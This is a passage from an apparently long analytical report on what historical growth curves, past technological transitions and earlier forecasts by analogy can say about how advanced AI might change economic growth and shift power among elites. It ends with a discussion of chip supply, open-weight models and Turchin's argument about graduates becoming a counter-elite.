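| Bronze, 3000–1000 BCE | 6th | 3.8 times (joint 1st) | 2,000 years (5th) | 6th |
| Writing, 3000–2000 BCE | 5th | 2.0 times (5th) | 1,000 years (4th) | 3rd |
| Gunpowder, 1400–1700 | 3rd | 2.1 times (4th) | 300 years (3rd) | 4th |
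| Printing, 1500–1600 | 4th | 1.3 times (6th) | 100 years (2nd) | 5th |
| Industrialisation, 1820–1913 | 2nd | 3.7 times (joint 1st) | 93 years (1st) | 2nd |

Bronze comes last for people and institutions but joint first for output. The metal can't explain much of the rise in output, since many farmers kept using stone tools. The output column includes all growth between the two dates, whatever its cause. Most of it came from population, which grew from about 14 million to 50 million, while income per head barely changed.

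Output rose by almost the same multiple in three episodes that took 7,000, 2,000 and 93 years. Farming and industrialisation are therefore about equal in size when measured by the total rise, but output doubled about every 3,700 years in the farming episode and about every 49 years in the industrial one.

The claim that AI will be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" could mean several things. Advanced AI would by definition affect a large share of workers, but the definition doesn't settle how much output would rise, how long the change would take, or whether governments and property would change. For example, AI systems could replace most office workers within ten years while the same families, firms and parties stayed in charge.

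### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson compares episodes by output alone. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years as a few long periods, or modes. The world economy doubled at a steady rate within each mode and moved to a much faster rate between modes.

His data come mainly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated ancient output from ancient population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, including a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago. He then combined an old mode, with output x, and a new one, with output y, as follows:

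Total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the economy is the sum of an old sector and a new one. The higher a is, the more sudden the change from the old sector to the new one. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. It gave only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

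Hanson also included the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared, as a kind of earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | How many times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. By his account, it was still partway through a slow change from farming to industry, and industry's contribution would not overtake farming's until 2020.

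To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will be faster than industry by one of the same three ratios. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode will begin, he assumes industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The next mode should then have begun in 1976 or 1996 if he uses hunting or farming as the earlier mode, or should begin in 2072 if he uses brain growth. When he counts the doublings slightly differently, he gets 2067, 2075 and 2120.

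Hanson admits that these numbers seem fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have seemed fantastic too. He suggests that computers replacing most human labour could bring about the next mode.

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks makes the forecast look far more precise than it is. If the three ratios are a random sample and their logarithms follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three and a half days to seven weeks. But one ratio depends on animal brains, and Hanson says that brain size isn't obviously comparable to economic output. With only the two jumps in the human economy, the interval runs from about an hour and a half to seven years. Seven years is slightly longer than the doubling time of industry, so the interval includes the possibility that the next mode would bring no acceleration.

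The forecast also depends on the form of the model. Hanson tried a simple sum of four growing sectors, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. This model includes a phase with a 58-year doubling time between farming and modern industry, so the ratios vary much more. The next doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years.

Hanson checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-sector model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next hundred years, and it actually grew 37-fold. This is impressive, although Hanson already knew how output had grown in the twentieth century when he chose the form of the model. The three-mode model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its doubling time for industry was nearly the same as when it was fitted to the full data, but it dated the main transition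 forty years later. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that most big changes are part of an existing mode and don't raise the growth rate. On that view, bronze, writing, gunpowder and printing all came within the farming mode, and only industrialisation began a new one. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI would start a new mode therefore has only one well-documented case from which to judge how that would affect elites.

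### One accelerating curve

Roodman fits a single curve to the same kind of data. Without its random shocks and a very small term for depreciation, his equation is:

Growth rate = s × (world output)ᴮ

If B were 0, the economy would always grow at the same rate. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent and the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. A plausible reason is that a larger economy supports more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists.

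World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's rule, the next three doublings should take 13, 9 and 6 years. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047.

He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as the limited supply of energy. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a huge increase in output.

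In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

Roodman's curve also fits badly in the period with the best data. Output grew faster than the curve predicts between 1820 and 1913, and more slowly from 1960 onwards. With his published coefficients, the curve predicts growth of about 7 per cent a year for an economy the size of the world's in 2019. Actual growth that year was about 3 per cent.

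If Roodman is right, farming and industrialisation are parts of one process, and the curve predicts their different speeds. If Hanson is right, they are separate events of a similar kind. Choosing between these views requires knowing how growth changed in the ten thousand years before 1800, and the evidence on that is very weak.

### Are the ancient figures good enough?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found very little support for the idea that modern growth continued a long-standing acceleration. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Most figures for earlier periods are, in his words, "extremely unreliable". As far as he can tell, the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in an influential paper by the economist Michael Kremer all go back to a single source.

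Roodman takes his early population figures from the same historical atlas as Kremer. He had even less data on income. He set income per head at $400 in 10,000 BCE, a guess at what people needed to survive, and filled most gaps before 1500 by assuming that it rose and fell with population. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per head falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, because population fell. Roodman points out this problem himself.

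He also tested how much errors in the figures might matter by raising all the estimates, the older ones by more, and then lowering them in the same way. The median date for infinite output moved only between 2043 and 2050. This is limited reassurance, because the test moves neighbouring estimates up or down together. It doesn't show what would happen if growth had come in bursts, or had stopped for a thousand years between two dates.

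Part of Garfinkel's criticism is aimed at the claim that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to output, which would make B equal to 1. Roodman's claim is weaker, and any B above 0 produces acceleration. But Garfinkel's objection to the data applies to both claims, and to Hanson's modes.

Hanson agrees that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". In *Testing My Growth Model* he suggests another way to test his model. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, about 5,000 years ago. A sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists have proposed, would therefore count against it. He thinks recent finds favour his model, but this test relies on tools and ornaments, which are indirect evidence of economic growth.

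Garfinkel is persuasive about the ancient figures, but his criticism doesn't make a further acceleration unlikely. *A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, notes that nobody seems to dispute that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than in any earlier period. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who trust none of the models. On this view, growth has sped up greatly before, for reasons that economists don't fully understand, so a forecaster should give some probability to it happening again. This is sensible, but it doesn't provide a date for the next acceleration or a doubling time for the economy.

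### Growth and the fall of elites

Even a perfectly accurate growth curve would be a poor guide to how quickly elites rise and fall. World output would have taken nearly 300 years to double at the sixteenth-century growth rate in Roodman's figures, but the Catholic clergy lost power in the Protestant German lands in about forty years. In the nineteenth century, output doubled in about fifty years, but Britain's landowners kept their position for roughly a century after the first cotton mills.

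The clergy fell faster than British landowners did, even though the economy grew faster during the landowners' decline. A prince could take a monastery's land by decree, while the changes that weakened the landowners took decades. So even if AI made the economy double every few weeks, existing elites wouldn't necessarily fall within weeks.

### Extrapolating the length of a transition

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* looks for a trend in how long the harm from a new technology lasts, which is close to what this report calls the transition period. According to the essay, farming brought about 10,000 years of worse health and shorter lives, while the harmful period of industrialisation was "closer to 100" years. The essay suggests that if the trend continues, AI could bring an "annus horribilis", which implies about a year of harm.

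The calculation behind this is simple. The harmful period shrank by a factor of 100 between farming and industry, so the next one should be 100 times shorter again:

Next period = (industrial period)² / farming period

Both inputs depend on when the count starts and stops. Many peoples took up farming thousands of years after the first farmers did, so 5,000 years is a defensible figure for them. For industry, a count based on British wages might stop in about 1840 and give roughly 50 years. A count that runs until clean water, schools and pensions had reached most industrial workers might give 150.

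| Farming | Industry | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| 5,000 years | 150 years | 4.5 years |
| 10,000 years | 50 years | 3 months |

The longest forecast is 18 times the shortest. The results vary so much because the formula squares the industrial period, so doubling that period makes the forecast four times as long.

The choice of episodes matters even more. The essay lists writing and iron among the great technologies but doesn't give the length of their harmful periods. If they count as steps between farming and industry, the harmful period shrank by a factor of 100 over three steps instead of one. That is a factor of about 4.6 per step, so the next harmful period would last about 22 years.

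Two episodes can't show whether there is a trend, and testing for one would take at least a third. A curve that shrinks by a constant factor can be fitted exactly to any two positive numbers if the second is smaller, so a perfect fit to 10,000 and 100 is no evidence of such a pattern.

Whether writing fits the trend depends on what counts as the end of the harm. If writing comes halfway between farming and industry, the trend predicts a harmful period of 1,000 years. That seems close if the harm ended when private archives multiplied in Mesopotamia, about 1,300 years after the first tablets at Uruk. It seems far too short if the harm lasted until most people in the world could read, which was still not the case 5,000 years after those tablets.

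The essay gives no reason to expect the same reduction every time, and other curves that fit the same two points lead to very different forecasts. For example, harmful periods might shrink towards a minimum of about forty years, roughly a working life, because many displaced workers never find equally good jobs and governments are slow to build new institutions. AI's harmful period would then last for decades.

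A shorter transition could also harm more people. Britain had an average of perhaps 20 million inhabitants during its hundred years of industrial hardship, which is at most 2 billion person-years. One bad year for everyone alive in 2019 would have been 7.6 billion person-years. But people in a one-year transition would have a good chance of living to see the benefits, unlike almost everyone who lived through the early millennia of farming.

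The essay doesn't rely heavily on the one-year figure. It accepts that the differences between so few cases could easily outweigh the base rate, and that the bad period might last only weeks. Its main forecast, which is more modest, gives 2 to 1 odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for some time along the way. Someone could accept those odds without believing in any trend in the length of transitions.

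### Does the time frame decide the answer?

Fisher and Severini argue that three questions divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how much history a forecaster should use, and whether technological progress will keep speeding up. They think nobody can settle these questions scientifically.

The choice of time frame affects the forecast. Income per head in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. A forecaster who starts there will probably expect similar growth to continue, while one who starts with the first farmers will see that growth has sped up enormously. Fisher and Severini find that mainstream academics often refuse to argue from very long periods. Acemoglu, for example, limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years.

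A short time frame rests on an assumption that needs defending, though, just as a long one does. Someone who uses only the last two centuries is assuming that whatever caused earlier accelerations has stopped working, while someone who uses the last twelve thousand years is assuming that the same process still operates, although people now have fewer children as they get richer.

Fisher and Severini imagine progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles that hold up everything that depends on them. Progress accelerates if innovations become easier more quickly than bottlenecks become harder, continues steadily if the two change at the same rate, and stagnates if bottlenecks become harder more quickly. As evidence for bottlenecks, they cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

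Roodman replies that economic growth can still accelerate while each unit of research achieves less, provided that a bigger economy funds enough extra research. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with either view. Advanced AI could matter a great deal here because it might supply extra researchers without human population growth.

Sceptics also have to choose a curve. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, argues that growth under competition usually follows an S-shape, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use in the United States and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini report that it has since reached about 92 per cent. An S-curve and an accelerating curve can look almost identical before the levelling off begins, so it is hard to choose between them from early data.

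Fisher and Severini understate how far evidence can change a forecaster's view of history. Archaeologists could find signs of a sudden leap that Hanson's model rules out. Roodman's curve implies growth of about 7 per cent a year for a world economy the size of 2019's, and faster growth for a larger one. Another decade of growth at around 3 per cent would therefore count heavily against it.

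## How have earlier forecasts by historical analogy turned out?

Some forecasts by historical analogy are now old enough to check. The American historian Henry Adams fitted an accelerating curve to history more than a century before Roodman did, and expected the curve to become vertical by 2025. Later forecasters compared automation with the Industrial Revolution, spaceflight with the railways, and the internet with the printing press.

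### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In 1904 Adams estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He took this as evidence of a general "law of acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. As Fisher and Severini recount, he predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

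The date came from a 1909 essay in which Adams divided history into phases, the length of each in years being the square root of the one before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after that about 4 years. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921. Adams also tried ending the mechanical phase in 2000, so that the next two phases would last 20 years and about 4.5 years and thought would reach its limit in 2025.

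Adams had to add a century to one phase to get the date that recent progress in AI might seem to confirm. His rule also gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a forecaster who counted in months would expect the electrical phase to last 60 months, or 5 years, instead of 17 years.

The trend in coal didn't last either. Doubling every decade would have multiplied the power from coal about 4,000 times between 1900 and 2020. But the world mined only about ten times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900. Even if each tonne yielded ten times as much useful power, the power from coal would have risen only about a hundredfold.

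Adams did better with a vaguer prediction. He wrote in a 1905 letter that explosives would reach "cosmic violence", and the United States dropped the first atomic bombs forty years later.

At about the same time, George Daniels of the New York Central railroad expected too little of transport, which he thought could hardly improve as much in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth. A writer in Natural History (2006) called this boneheaded, though on speed alone Daniels was not far wrong. An express train at 60 miles an hour was about seven or eight times as fast as a stagecoach, and a jet airliner is about nine times as fast as that train. Daniels wrongly assumed that progress would slow once railways had matured, when other people were about to develop cars and aeroplanes.

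### The automation debate

In the 1950s and 1960s many Americans feared that computers and automatic machinery would cause mass unemployment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener based his forecast on the Industrial Revolution, when machines made human muscle less valuable by competing with it. He expected computers to do the same to the human brain, at least for routine decisions. In 1950 he predicted unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He thought the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established.

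In 1964 a group of activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computerised production was as different from industrial production as industry had been from farming, and that it would need less and less human labour. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

Instead, unemployment in the United States fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and employment grew by about a third between 1950 and 1970. A government commission reported in 1966 that weak demand, more than automation, had caused the high unemployment of previous years. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Workers in some trades still suffered badly, much as the handloom weavers had. The number of soft-coal miners fell by more than half in the 1950s, partly because of new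 machinery.

In 1965, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was right, however, not to expect mass unemployment. He thought people could keep doing the work at which machines had the smallest advantage over them, as they had after earlier waves of mechanisation.

Optimists about AI can fairly point out that people have warned about unemployment from automation before. But the debate between Wiener and Simon was a poor test of what happens to workers when machines can do most mental work, because the machines of 1970 couldn't do it. Wiener expected computers to become that capable sooner than they did. If they had been that capable by 1970, his prediction about unemployment might have been more accurate, or Simon might still have been right.

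### Railways and spaceflight

In the early 1960s NASA paid the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to study how the space programme would affect society. One result was *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), a collection of essays edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish. According to *The Societal Impact of Space Flight* (Dick, 2008), Mazlish and his contributors regarded historical analogy as "suggestive, but not predictive".

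Mazlish's rules for using analogies are still good advice. He wanted researchers to compare whole systems in detail, including their economics and politics, instead of matching one feature of the railway with one feature of the rocket. He also wanted them to sample many relationships, so that they don't pick only the ones that fit, and to expect the effects of an invention to change as it develops and to vary between countries. He wrote that every major invention will help some areas and "blight others".

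He also saw that an earlier invention can change how people respond to a later one, a problem that no amount of care removes. People in the nineteenth century had to get used to the idea that technology could shrink distances, but their descendants took it for granted. A later invention might therefore have less effect on people's ideas even if it was technically more impressive. Analogies with AI have the same problem, since everyone who encounters AI has already lived with computers.

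Most of the contributors wrote about railways and added a few paragraphs about space at the end, though one added none. The economist Kenneth Boulding compared these endings to the ritual praise of Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books.

The economist Robert Fogel made the clearest predictions. He expected that rockets would not revolutionise transport on Earth, that the space programme would produce few valuable by-products for other industries, and that its most important benefit might be knowledge from exploration. He was right about transport, but part of his reasoning was wrong, because he assumed supersonic airliners would soon be common and a rocket could therefore save a passenger five hours at most. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde, its European counterpart, made its last flight in 2003. Fogel's emphasis on exploration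 looks weaker now that so many people and businesses depend on satellites for navigation and communication.

Fogel based little of his forecast about transport on the railway. He compared rockets directly with the aircraft they would compete against. He also noticed that canals could have done much of the railway's work, whereas only a rocket could reach space.

Mazlish suggested that one of the space programme's greatest effects might be on how people saw the Earth. Astronauts photographed the Earth from lunar orbit in 1968, and the first Earth Day followed in 1970. Dick cites the writer Marina Benjamin, who thinks the timing was no coincidence. Mazlish seems to have been right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows how much the pictures added to an environmental movement that was already growing.

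The analogy was also a reason to be patient about spaceflight's effects. Dick reports that American railways had their greatest impact fifty years after they began, and that after twenty years builders were still adding more miles of canal than of railway. By 2007, spaceflight was fifty years old and had not had a comparable effect. Dick thought its impact might still exceed the railway's. That could be true, but he gave no date for it, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

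NASA has also used history for the easier task of finding policies to copy. In *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce*, Launius (2014) looks for such policies in past public works and cooperation between government and business.

### Printing and the internet

Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, gave a fuller argument for his analogy than most forecasters do. Writing for the research organisation RAND, he argued that printing was the first true one-to-many medium, because it let one person reach thousands of readers quickly, and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, because they let thousands of people reach and answer one another. Anybody could buy a radio transmitter in the 1920s, but limited frequencies and government rules kept radio from becoming a many-to-many medium. Dewar thought printing and networked computers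 were the two great breakthroughs in recorded communication, so their effects might be similar in size.

He then listed changes each medium made. Printers could correct a book in its next edition, while people on a network could correct a document immediately. Printed indexes saved readers from relying on memory, and computers could search the full text. From these parallels he predicted that the internet would change society as profoundly as printing had, that people would need decades to see its full effects, and that the information age "will be dominated by unintended consequences". He also advised governments to leave the internet unregulated.

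The three predictions have held up well, although almost any important technology would have fulfilled them. The internet has changed shopping, politics, friendship and work, and many of the changes surprised the people who built it. But Dewar didn't say how to tell whether these changes were as profound as the Reformation, or what share of the consequences had to be unintended.

His more specific forecasts came from other sources. He extrapolated from recent trends to predict that about half of American households would have a computer by 2010 and 30 per cent would be online, figures he described as very conservative. The real figures were about 77 and 71 per cent, but this doesn't test the comparison with printing. He also declared that copyright "will not work on networked computers", following the writer John Perry Barlow. Piracy cost the music industry a great deal after 1999, but copyright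 survived, and streaming companies now pay to license the songs their customers play.

Dewar's advice on regulation is the best test of the analogy, because he took it directly from the history of printing. He argued that the countries that regulated the press least gained the most, citing the Islamic empires' suppression of printing as an example. That example is doubtful, because the evidence for an Ottoman ban is weak. His prediction has also had mixed results for the internet. The United States regulated the internet lightly and came to lead the industry. China censored it heavily from the start, yet over the next twenty-five years its economy grew more than tenfold in dollar terms, and some of the world's largest internet companies emerged there.

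The paper has little about who would gain power. Dewar mentioned that people who saw the future clearly could make fortunes, and that slow-moving institutions might decline as the medieval Church had. His RAND colleague Carl Builder went further and argued that information technology could weaken the nation-state as printing had weakened the Church. National governments are still in charge, and many use the internet to watch their citizens. Neither man's analogy pointed to the new elite, the founders and owners of a few enormous companies. A few firms came to control how people find what others have published, whereas a forecaster who thinks of the internet as a medium in which everyone can publish would expect power to spread out.

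Dewar called his work "speculation of the highest order" and said that he had four weeks of funding for it. *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, a later chapter by Dewar and Ang, treated the history of printing mainly as an aid to making policy under serious uncertainty.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Source case | Clear enough to fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: thought reaches its limit in 1921 or 2025 | Coal and earlier phases of history | Partly | Wrong |
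| Daniels: less progress in transport after 1900 | Nineteenth-century transport | Partly | Mostly wrong |
| Wiener: mass unemployment within about twenty years | Industrial Revolution | Yes | Wrong |
| Simon: no mass unemployment | Earlier mechanisation | Yes | Right |
| Fogel: no revolution in transport from rockets | Railways | Yes | Right |
| Dewar: profound, slow and unintended changes | Printing | Hardly | Right |
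| Dewar: countries gain by not regulating | Printing | Partly | Mixed |

The two clear successes, Simon's and Fogel's, were both predictions that something dramatic would not happen. Such forecasts are usually safer because most technologies don't cause upheavals. A forecaster could therefore build a good record by always predicting no upheaval, despite missing every one that occurred.

Seven forecasts can't show how often historical analogies work. People remember Adams because his date fell during an AI boom, and Simon because he was so wrong about machines. Nobody has collected all such forecasts, including the dull ones, and scored them by rules fixed in advance.

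### An experiment with structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong came closest to a proper test in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute between American football players and their clubs, and asked them to choose what happened from a short list of possible decisions. Some experts used only their judgement. The others first listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was, and noted which decision on the list matched its outcome. Green and Armstrong then used the decision matched to the most similar conflict as the forecast.

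Suppose an expert asked about a nurses' pay dispute remembers two earlier strikes. One went to arbitration, and the expert rates it 8 out of 10 for similarity. In the other, the hospital gave in, and the expert rates it 5. The researchers would record a forecast of arbitration, whatever the expert expected. This prevents experts from reaching a conclusion first and then looking for a precedent that supports it.

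| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Analogies made the forecasts considerably more accurate, and expertise without them added almost nothing. But there were only about a hundred forecasts in each of the two main groups, so the gap of 14 percentage points is about two standard errors. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because all the forecasts concerned the same eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong also didn't randomly assign people to have two analogies and direct experience. The experts who had both may have known more about that kind of conflict, in which case forcing someone else to think of a second analogy might not help. Working with other people didn't improve the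 forecasts.

Structured analogies probably wouldn't work as well for advanced AI. There have been thousands of strikes and takeover bids, and an expert may have worked on several. Nobody alive has direct experience of the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing, so no forecaster could belong to the group that got 60 per cent right. Unions and employers also want much the same things from one strike to the next, whereas advanced AI could do the work of many of the people involved.

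Green and Armstrong also supplied the list of possible outcomes. Any list of AI's effects written now may omit the most important ones, as a list of printing's effects written in 1450 would have omitted the Reformation. There is also no agreed way to rate similarity. One historian might give industrialisation 8 out of 10 and printing 5, and another might do the reverse. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, that disagreement alone would determine whether they forecast a century of slow change or the fall of an elite within forty years.

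### Analogies that justify a decision

Politicians often compare a crisis with an earlier one. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested whether they choose the comparison only after deciding what to do, by examining why President Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Johnson's advisers kept comparing Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953.

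Khong concluded that the comparison with Korea influenced the advisers and was more than an excuse, because they used it in private as well as in public and because it explains the details of what they chose. In 1950 China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced deep into North Korea. In 1965 the advisers wanted to avoid repeating this, so they favoured gradual bombing and a ground war in South Vietnam over an all-out attack on North Vietnam. Anyone who only needed an excuse for fighting could have used Korea to defend either plan.

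But sincere analogies can still be bad. Khong found that the officials chose precedents for their surface similarities and kept them even when colleagues pointed out the differences. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote in 1964 that Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate, troops from many allies, and a stable government to defend against a conventional invasion. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues argued against that comparison too, and the United States lost the war.

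Khong's test also works for forecasts about AI. If a writer's analogy explains only why they are hopeful or frightened, they may have chosen it to match their mood. The analogy is more likely to have shaped their thinking if it leads them to a specific prediction that they wouldn't have made from their general outlook alone.

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, describes how often decision-makers use the first comparison that comes to mind or the one that best supports their case. One of its examples is a failed forecast. In early 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated and some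 of them had developed a rare form of paralysis.

Neustadt and May recommend writing down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then listing how it resembles and differs from the past one. They also recommend asking what evidence would change the decision, as Russell Alexander, a public health professor, did in 1976. He asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile the swine flu vaccine instead of using it at once. Nobody gave him a proper answer. If they had agreed on one, the months without an outbreak might have changed the plan.

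### How people forecast AI now

Historical analogy has only a small place in formal AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, mainly covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, the extrapolation of recent trends, and scenarios. It recommends bringing in historians of technology, econometricians and others to find blind spots and challenge shared assumptions. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

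Other methods of forecasting advanced AI have no proven record. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against. The forecasts are also unstable. In one large survey, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. These methods also mostly address when such systems will arrive, whereas people usually turn to history to ask what will happen afterwards.

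Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures and agreeing in advance on what would change the plan. For example, they say forecasters should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research. Forecasters who argue from history could answer Alexander's question in the same way, by stating now which developments would make them give up their analogy.

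## Which historical mechanisms apply to advanced AI?

Three mechanisms from the historical cases might also apply to advanced AI. People who control a scarce input can grow powerful by deciding who gets it. People who lose their livelihoods in knowledge work can organise against the government. And rulers who stop needing workers and soldiers can stop making concessions to them. Each mechanism would apply only if AI met certain conditions. Some evidence about those conditions already exists, but it comes from less capable systems.

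### Chips, models and a four-month lead

The Anatolian kings could charge tolls because tin had to pass through places they held. A few companies hold similar positions in the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. There are also few big customers. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. (OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the seven, but they depend on several of them for money and computing power.) The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training the largest models was becoming about 2.4 times as expensive each year and would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

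Trained models are much harder to keep from other people. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computers can then run a copy. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap was about four months.

How much a lead of four months is worth depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the followers move along the same path as the leader, and whatever matters most, say the amount of research a model can do in a day, doubles at a steady rate. Then:

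Leader's advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

A four-month lead is modest if AI improves slowly, and enormous if AI systems begin to speed up their own development. Its value also depends on what the leader can do in that time. The lead will hardly matter to a hospital that takes three years to approve new software, but a government that used the four months to disable a rival's air defences might keep the benefit long after the rival had caught up.

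An elite needs lasting control, so a company that is four months ahead has to maintain its lead or turn it into something more durable, such as long contracts or an army that can't operate without the company. Maintaining a lead is hard when rivals are close behind. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another index. No single company can control access to advanced AI the way a king could control the only mountain pass, though a few companies together might.

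Open-weight models also spread power less than their four-month lag behind the leader suggests. Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer who waits four months needs only about 30 per cent less computing power. Training on answers from the leader's models can reduce this further, but then the developer relies on the leader staying ahead. Most developers of leading open-weight models are therefore rich companies, and they could stop releasing their models' weights.

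Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A small firm can rent enough for its own use but can't run a million copies at once. In Childe's terms, models are more like iron and computing power is more like tin. If power comes from having a good model, that power should spread within months. If it comes from running far more copies than anyone else, the owners of data centres could become a lasting elite even if every model were free. Some of those owners, such as Microsoft and Google, were already very powerful before chatbots, so they would count as an old elite keeping its place. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are better candidates for elite formation, but they have been prominent for only a few years.

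### Graduates as a counter-elite

Scribes were useful to rulers but gained little power of their own. AI may make many of the scribes' modern successors less useful, and Turchin thinks this would be dangerous for governments.

Turchin's essay on ChatGPT compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, partly because of cars and tractors. The horses could do nothing about it. American men without degrees have done better than horses but worse than other workers. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, which Turchin blames more on their loss of bargaining power than on technology. Many of them are angry, but he argues that the masses don't make revolutions unless they are led by a "counter-elite" of people who have broken with the governing elite or failed to get into it. Highly educated people have the skills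 and contacts to lead a revolution, and AI threatens their jobs.

Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. By 2020, about a quarter of new law graduates' reported salaries clustered near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Many graduates in the lower cluster owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and he expects about a decade of severe instability.

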